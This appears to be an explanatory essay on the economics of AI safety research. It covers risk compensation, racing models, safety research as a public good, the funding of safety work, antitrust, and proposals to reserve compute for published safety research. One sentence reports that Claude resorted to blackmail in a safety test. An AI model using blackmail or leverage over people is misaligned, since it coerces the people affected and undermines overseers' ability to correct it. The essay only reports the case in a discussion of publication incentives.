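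Some safety progress could encourage developers to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause, race or move at any speed in between. They risk disaster only when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises over time. Faster safety progress favours pausing, presumably because the firms would have a shorter wait for safety to catch up. But a lower risk of disaster once they are ahead of the threshold favours racing. A method that speeds up safety research and a safeguard that makes recklessness less dangerous could therefore push the same firms in opposite directions.

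Safety research could also backfire if the safeguards it produces take too much time or money to adopt. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without regulation only cautious developers will adopt new safeguards, which will slow them down. Investors will then prefer their faster rivals, and a reckless developer will end up in the lead. The post calls for more work on regulation, but its argument also supports lowering the alignment tax, because careful developers can adopt a safeguard that takes almost no extra time or money without losing ground.

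### Which developer to help

Someone with a limited budget might expect to reduce risk most by helping the more careful of two rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show that this can fail. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If $X_p$ is the compute a developer spends on performance and $X_s$ is what it spends on safety, then

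$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is performance and $s$ is the odds of avoiding a disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly the results grow with compute. $\theta$ is the safety tax, or how much harder safety gets as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' combined performance.

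For identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$ and more likely if it is above. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. When developers double their spending on both safety and performance, $s$, the odds of avoiding disaster, changes by a factor of $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. With a $\theta$ of 0.5, the odds improve by 19 percent. With a $\theta$ of 1.5, they get 16 percent worse, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

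Next, Jensen and colleagues considered cheaper compute for only one developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, since nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, so the leader gains nothing from improving performance further. But a modest subsidy can increase the danger, because it may give the developer a small lead that its rival tries to close by cutting corners on safety.

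Giving cheaper compute to a slightly more careful developer can raise the total risk. A developer counts as careful here if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. Its less careful rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not add enough safety to make up for this. Sometimes the same subsidy would do more good if it went to the less careful developer, because that developer would feel less pressure to cut back on safety and the careful one would respond less recklessly than its rival would. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, however, helping the careful developer is better, at least when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

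Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, and they don't claim to have proved them. The results also depend on what "careful" means. If it instead means having more to lose from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer.

The main limitation here is that their subsidy buys performance as well as safety. A developer that gets cheap chips can use them all to build a stronger model. A free guard model or set of safety tests is more like an increase in $A$, because it makes safety easier without directly helping the developer win. The finding about slightly more careful developers is therefore a good argument against handing out cheap compute in the hope that recipients will use it well, but a much weaker one against giving away safety tools. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary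 of the work, suggests making discounts conditional on something like passing a safety audit.

A free safety tool can still improve performance indirectly if the developer spends the money it saves on training. In an earlier example, ready-made tools saved a small developer $15 million a year on its safety team, which would pay for 7.5 million extra chip-hours of training at $2 an hour. But a developer that had no safety team saves nothing from a free tool, so this compensation is also more likely at developers that already take safety seriously.

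### What would show risk compensation in AI

The best experimental evidence so far comes from a game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, a player could develop safely and move forward one step, or develop unsafely and move forward one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

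If players compensated for lower risk, those facing a maximum risk of 60 percent should have played unsafely more often than those facing 90 percent. The researchers had planned this comparison and found no significant difference. Unplanned analyses suggested that players paid more attention to their rivals than to the maximum risk. They were more likely to play unsafely after an opponent had done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play.

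These results don't rule out compensation. Both risks were high. The group with a maximum of 10 percent seemed to differ more from the other two, though not significantly once the game was under way. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. If the results carry over to companies, a safety measure's effect on a developer's position relative to its rivals may matter more than its effect on the danger.

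Real developers would be harder to study because a researcher would need to know a developer's release plans before it adopted a safety measure, what it released afterwards, and what similar developers did without the measure. A rise in capability after adoption wouldn't by itself prove that the measure caused it, because models improve every few months anyway. Compensation may also take years, so a lack of change in the months after a safety method is published wouldn't rule it out.

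Internal records would help most. A memo approving a stronger model because a new safeguard was ready would be direct evidence of compensation, though not evidence that total risk had gone up. Some compensation is built into safety frameworks. A developer that promises to release a model whenever the estimated risk is below a fixed limit can respond to each safety advance by releasing something more capable, until the estimated risk reaches the limit again. That may be acceptable if the limit is low and the estimate is accurate.

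### The commercial effect of training on human feedback

Training on human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed example of safety research with a commercial side effect. Paul Christiano worked on the method from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards aligning more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 attracted much money and competition. Critics argue that such practical alignment work speeds up AI development, because few customers or investors want a chatbot that behaves as badly as Tay, the Microsoft bot that posted racist messages in 2016. *What just happened?* goes further, arguing that alignment research is not robustly good for the world under any widespread definition.

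Much of this effect occurred because human feedback directly improved the product, so developers could sell more of it without deciding to accept more danger. This isn't risk compensation, and the safety-performance tradeoff model leaves it out because it assumes that safety work doesn't raise the limit on performance. Risk compensation could also have happened if more reliable behaviour made companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

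Christiano defends work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), though he doesn't think every advance in RLHF counts as progress in alignment. He argues that developers will need the engineering skills used in RLHF to carry out later alignment methods, even very different ones. He also warns that if safety researchers avoided every problem whose solution might make AI more useful, they could have huge trouble putting their ideas into practice.

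The size of the commercial effect depends on what would have happened otherwise. One commenter on the post argues that the team behind ChatGPT already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have built this or something equally good. Other researchers were publishing simpler ways to make models follow instructions at about the same time. OpenAI had also already been selling access to similar models without causing a comparable sensation, which suggests that the easy chat interface was a large part of ChatGPT's appeal.

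In another comment, the writer accepts a rough estimate that ChatGPT added $10 billion of investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. The writer guesses that this increase of 2 to 5 percent could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The estimate covers ChatGPT as a whole, so the share due to human feedback would be smaller, but the writer also thought that ChatGPT had sped up AI in other ways. These are informal guesses from early 2023, and nobody has a reliable way to check them.

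One defence of the original research is that someone else would have invented the method anyway. If so, the research did little commercial harm, but it also deserves little credit for making later models safer. If not, the researchers were responsible for more of both the harm and the safety improvement.

Training on human feedback spread quickly because it improved the product, and a better product also brings in more money for the next model. Filtering weapons-related biology out of training data does little to improve the product, so it is unlikely to attract investors, but an indifferent developer also has little reason to do it.

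## Who pays for safety research that everyone can use

Somebody has to pay to invent a safety measure, even one that is free to download, and the inventor can't recover the money by selling it. Published safety research is a public good because many people can use it at once and those who paid for it can't easily exclude those who didn't. For example, once a filtering method is published, other developers can use it and have no reason to pay.

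Suppose a research project would cost $10 million and save each of five developers $3 million. Together they would save $15 million, so the project is worth doing even before counting the benefit to everyone else. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $7 million. The five could split the cost at $2 million each, but each would do better if the other four paid. If they all wait for the others to pay, the research doesn't get done.

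Even when a company has done safety research, other developers may never see it, because the company can leave it unpublished to keep competitors from using it. More funding may not solve this, since the company has already paid for the work and lacks only a good reason to publish it.

Whether a company is more likely to hide safety research or not fund it at all depends on how much the company benefits from the research. Companies will pay for work that makes their products more reliable, but they may then want to hide it from competitors. They have less reason to hide research on preventing a catastrophe, but also little commercial incentive to start it, because few customers will choose a supplier for slightly reducing a risk that all of humanity shares. Laggards would most readily adopt the research that improves products, which is also the research that companies have most reason to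 hide.

### Why strong developers might pay for weak ones

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this with two other cases. For a weakest-link good, only the smallest contribution counts, as when a dike protects a village only up to the height of its lowest stretch. For a best-shot good, only the largest counts, as when one laboratory's cure serves everybody.

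Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. A family can't leave its stretch of a dike, a weakest-link good, to the neighbours, because neglecting it would flood the family's own house. But a laboratory can easily wait for another to find a cure, which is a best-shot good. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed these predictions.

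Inventing a safety method is close to a best-shot good, since one effective method can serve every developer. Using it is closer to a weakest-link good, since the least careful developer can cause a catastrophe for everyone. In theory, free riding should therefore be worst at the research stage, which is a good argument for publicly funding that research.

Weakest-link goods have problems too. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* found that if participants don't know one another's costs, even the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is inefficient. AI developers know little about what safety costs their rivals. Some participants may also be too poor to contribute much, and richer ones may gain by helping them. Jayaraman and Kanbur's *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (1999) showed that a rich country can benefit from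 giving money to a poor one when the poor country's contribution limits a good they share, such as control of an infectious disease.

A small example, based on the model in Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, shows how this works. A leading developer has 10 units of money and a laggard has 2. Each divides its money between its own purposes, $c$, and safety, $g$. The safety they share, $G$, is the smaller of their two contributions, and each developer's payoff is

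$$\sqrt{c\,G}, \qquad G = \min(g_{\text{leader}},\, g_{\text{laggard}})$$

With this payoff, the laggard will spend at most half its money on safety. The leader matches that amount, because spending more would achieve nothing.

| Arrangement | Shared safety | Leader keeps | Leader's payoff | Laggard keeps | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1 | 9 | 3.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Leader gives 2 units of money | 2 | 6 | 3.46 | 2 | 2.00 |
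| Leader supplies 2.5 units of safety directly | 2.5 | 5 | 3.54 | 2 | 2.24 |

Although the leader cares only about its own payoff, it is better off in both cases where it helps the laggard. It does best by paying for all of the laggard's safety, even though the laggard then stops contributing.

Lei and colleagues compared giving money with helping directly in an experiment with 140 students in New Zealand. The students played 30 rounds in pairs, one as a rich country and the other as a poor one, and most could give only one kind of help. The theory predicted that both kinds would work equally well for the amounts of money in the experiment. Instead, money produced more of the shared good when the pair started with 6.25 and 3.75 units, and direct help produced more when they started with 8.25 and 1.75. When the rich players could choose, they preferred to help directly, even when this wasn't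 in their interest. Pairs generally supplied too little of the good under either method.

This is a game between students, and it leaves out the hardest part of the AI problem, which is a laggard that cares less about safety than the leader does. The model assumes that both value safety equally, so the laggard spends half of any gift on it. A laggard that didn't care about safety would spend the money on a better AI model. Helping such a laggard directly is more promising, provided it doesn't object to the safety measure and the helper pays to install it. The Multilateral Fund did something similar when it paid for factories to convert to ozone-safe chemicals.

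Jayaraman and Kanbur found the opposite for best-shot goods, which they thought might include high-tech research. Moving money from the richer country to the poorer one reduces the supply of the good, because it takes resources from the country doing the research. Leading developers should therefore do the research themselves and help laggards adopt the results, rather than pay each laggard to start its own research programme.

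### Safety research that companies keep private

Leading companies leave some safety research unpublished, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said informally that getting permission to publish had become harder, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. Another former employee said the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish before OpenAI closed it.

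The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the company had become particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models.

Two Anthropic researchers gave a more favourable account. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

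These accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous, and the companies may have changed their policies since. The report on Google DeepMind also covers generative AI research in general, so it doesn't show how many safety papers the embargo delayed. An outside auditor could settle the question by comparing a company's completed safety projects with its publications.

Companies may have innocent reasons for leaving much of their safety research unpublished. Writing a paper takes time researchers could spend on the next experiment, and many results are small improvements that matter only for one company's systems. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Research on scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check, can also make models more capable, so a company might reasonably worry that publishing it would speed up rivals.

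But publishing can also hurt a company that has done nothing wrong. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, many news stories vilified Claude. A rival that never ran such a test, or kept quiet about the result, avoided that publicity. Companies may also hold research back to stay ahead of competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that self-driving car companies share little crash data partly because they treat safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

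### Grants, prizes and tax credits

The main proposals for paying for safety research or getting companies to share it differ in who pays and who chooses the work.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who chooses the work | What laggards get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led grants | Governments, charities and some companies | A government institute | Whatever the researchers publish |
| Industry fund | Leading developers and charities | The developers' association | Whatever the researchers publish |
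| Tax credit | Taxpayers | Each company | A discount on their own research |
| Prize | A government or charity | Whoever sets the target | The winning method, if the rules require publication |
| Clearer antitrust rules | Almost nobody | The companies that cooperate | Little, unless the others include them |
| Minimum share of compute | Developers and their customers | Each company, with auditors checking | Published code and results |

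The Alignment Project, launched in 2025, is an example of a government-led grant fund. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, up to £1 million each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund (the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The institute chooses the projects, and OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice (Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*). Recipients also get cloud computing and credits for using AI models (OpenGrants' *The Alignment Project*).

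The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has a smaller fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts it at just over $10 million since late 2023 and says that the latest recipients came from more than 100 proposals. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says that the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so the companies' association now oversees grants for independent tests of models like theirs. A government institute is in a better position to fund research that might embarrass a developer, though this doesn't prove that the Forum's choices are biased.

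Both funds are tiny compared with spending on AI. The first round of the Alignment Project was worth about $36 million, an amount OpenAI plans to spend on compute every six hours or so in 2026. Governments have begun to offer more. In October 2026 the UK promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

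Companies can also contribute services. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will offer a British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At face value, that is more than seven times the Alignment Project's first round, though credits cost a company less than cash if it has spare capacity. The credits are for defending against biological threats, so they may do little to make AI models safer.

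Prizes are attractive because the sponsor pays only for success, but they need a target that judges can check. Judges could easily measure whether a new guard model uses half as much compute as an existing one, or whether a test finds a fault that someone planted in a model. They would have much more trouble deciding whether a test finds every hidden aim in a model. IFP, an American think tank, recommends philanthropic prizes for technology that verifies how people are using AI chips. It also recommends research programmes at two US government agencies and at least $84 million a year for the government's centre for AI standards.

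A tax credit would let companies deduct part of their safety spending from their tax bills. It is easy to expand, but companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary product work as safety. They also wouldn't have to publish anything to get the credit unless the law required it. A tax on AI chips could instead raise money for grants. A 0.1 percent tax on $50 billion of compute would bring in $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's first round.

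Jensen and colleagues found that developers who get cheap compute may use it to race faster. Compute grants to outside researchers avoid this danger.

### Antitrust law and sharing between rivals

Some companies say they would cooperate more on safety if they were sure it was legal. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that American law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. Courts judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Most safety cooperation would probably pass that test, but a cautious company may not want to risk a lawsuit. Felstead suggests this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

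An agreement to pause development is the hardest case because it looks like competitors agreeing to restrict output. OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. A company can decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting a rival probably requires an agreement, which could be illegal.

Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the uncertainty. Congress could extend a law that protects joint research so that it also covers pauses tied to specific dangers. It could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust rules. Regulators could act sooner by restoring the guidelines on cooperation that they withdrew in December 2024 and adding explicit protection for safety research. Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a particular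 plan in advance.

These changes would cost the public almost nothing, but laggards might gain little from them. A company can publish a safety method without making an agreement with anyone, so antitrust law can't explain why a company keeps its methods secret. Clearer rules would mainly help companies exchange sensitive results in private. The Frontier Model Forum already has a programme for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. A developer outside such a group would benefit only if the group's members became safer or later published what they had learned.

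### Requiring a share of compute for published safety research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes a rule mainly intended to slow the most advanced AI development. The rule would also address safety research that is not being done or is kept secret. American developers would have to devote a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25 percent, to safety research that they publish, or donate that compute to safety nonprofits. At least another 70 percent would go to serving outside customers, leaving about 5 percent for making models more capable.

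A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since many projects involve both. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check mainly that the company publishes its code and results. A company that used compute meant for safety research to improve its models would have little reason to do so, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor through publication.

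Companies won't run safety experiments on their most advanced systems if publication means revealing how those systems work. The proposal allows exceptions for code that would expose a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The share of compute would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if all of it ended up advancing capabilities. The government would raise the share if the arrangement produced useful safety research.

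Five percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is $2.5 billion, about 70 times the Alignment Project's first funding round. Laggards everywhere could read the results, and the rule would also require American laggards to do such research. But it wouldn't guarantee good ideas, since a company with two or three safety staff could comply by running large, dull experiments. Donating the compute to an experienced nonprofit might achieve more.

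IFP prefers a more conditional approach. It would have the government identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move resources from that research to safety or useful applications only after it crosses a danger threshold.

### Where the extra compute should come from

A developer that has to do more safety research can take the compute either from its customers or from its work on better models. Gan, the economist who modelled the three-company race, compares these choices for a single developer in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). This second model starts with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. It covers roughly the same stage of AI progress as the first model, and that stage takes 18 months at the starting split.

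The danger per month at any point is

$$\lambda = (h + k\,v)\,e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month, $k$ is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and $v$ is the speed of progress. $S$ is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces all later danger. Gan assumes that half of the initial rate of learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Tripling that share from 5 to 15 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about 37 percent.

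Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the services they get but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it ends. The better choice depends on how much of that compute customers could use. In the main version of the model, customers should give up compute now if they would end up with more than 63.5 percent of all compute, which is the funding threshold. Below this threshold, capability research should give some up too.

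The table shows what happens when customers provide all the extra compute and lose the equivalent of about 2.1 months of service at the period's average level.

| Plan | Safety's share | Customers' share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Same shares throughout | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| One change of shares | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
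| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | Rises as safety's share falls | 51.0% |

Most of the reduction in risk from 75 to 51 percent comes from using more compute for safety, and the rest comes from using it early. Early use helps because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and because compute is worth less to customers while the models are weaker. Also allowing cuts to capability research would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point at this level of sacrifice.

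These figures are a scenario's assumptions and results, not forecasts. The initial risk of 75 percent is an assumption, as in the three-company model. Gan also assumes that safety research works well, setting its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent.

The recommendation about where safety compute should come from also depends on how compute is initially split between capability research and customers. If capability research uses more than about 64 percent, it should give up some compute for safety, however much customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That suggests taking safety compute from capability research, but the 73 percent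 includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

Gan's model has only one developer and represents a rival as a limit on how far progress can be delayed. It therefore leaves out how laggards would benefit if the developer published what it learned, and how they might use the delay to catch up.

### Paying for work that would happen anyway

A subsidy is wasted if it pays for research that a company would have done without it. Suppose a company already spends $100 million a year on safety, and a 20 percent tax credit persuades it to spend another $10 million. The credit costs taxpayers $22 million, or $2.20 for each extra dollar of research. A credit on only the added spending would cost $2 million, but the company could relabel old work to claim more.

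Minimum shares of compute for safety research have a similar problem, because careful developers may already be close to the minimum. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels, that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in 2026. If research used about 70 percent of Anthropic's total compute, safety used about 4 percent of the total. A 5 percent minimum would then add little safety research at Anthropic, though it could get much more of the existing work published. It would probably add far more research at a developer such as xAI.

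Safety research can also make models more capable. Publication removes a company's incentive to disguise capability work as safety, but it doesn't stop a useful discovery from speeding up all developers, as training on human feedback may have done. In Gan's model, uncertainty about whether safety work also advances capabilities causes much larger mistakes in allocating compute than uncertainty about how productive the work is. The AI Futures Project would watch for this effect and adjust the required share.

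Funders can reduce both kinds of waste by choosing research that greatly benefits the public but has little commercial value, such as filtering weapons-related biology from training data. Companies are less likely to do this work themselves or to use it to build stronger products. Funders may also have to pay for adoption to get indifferent laggards to use the results. For example, they could pay to filter a developer's training data, which takes little compute.
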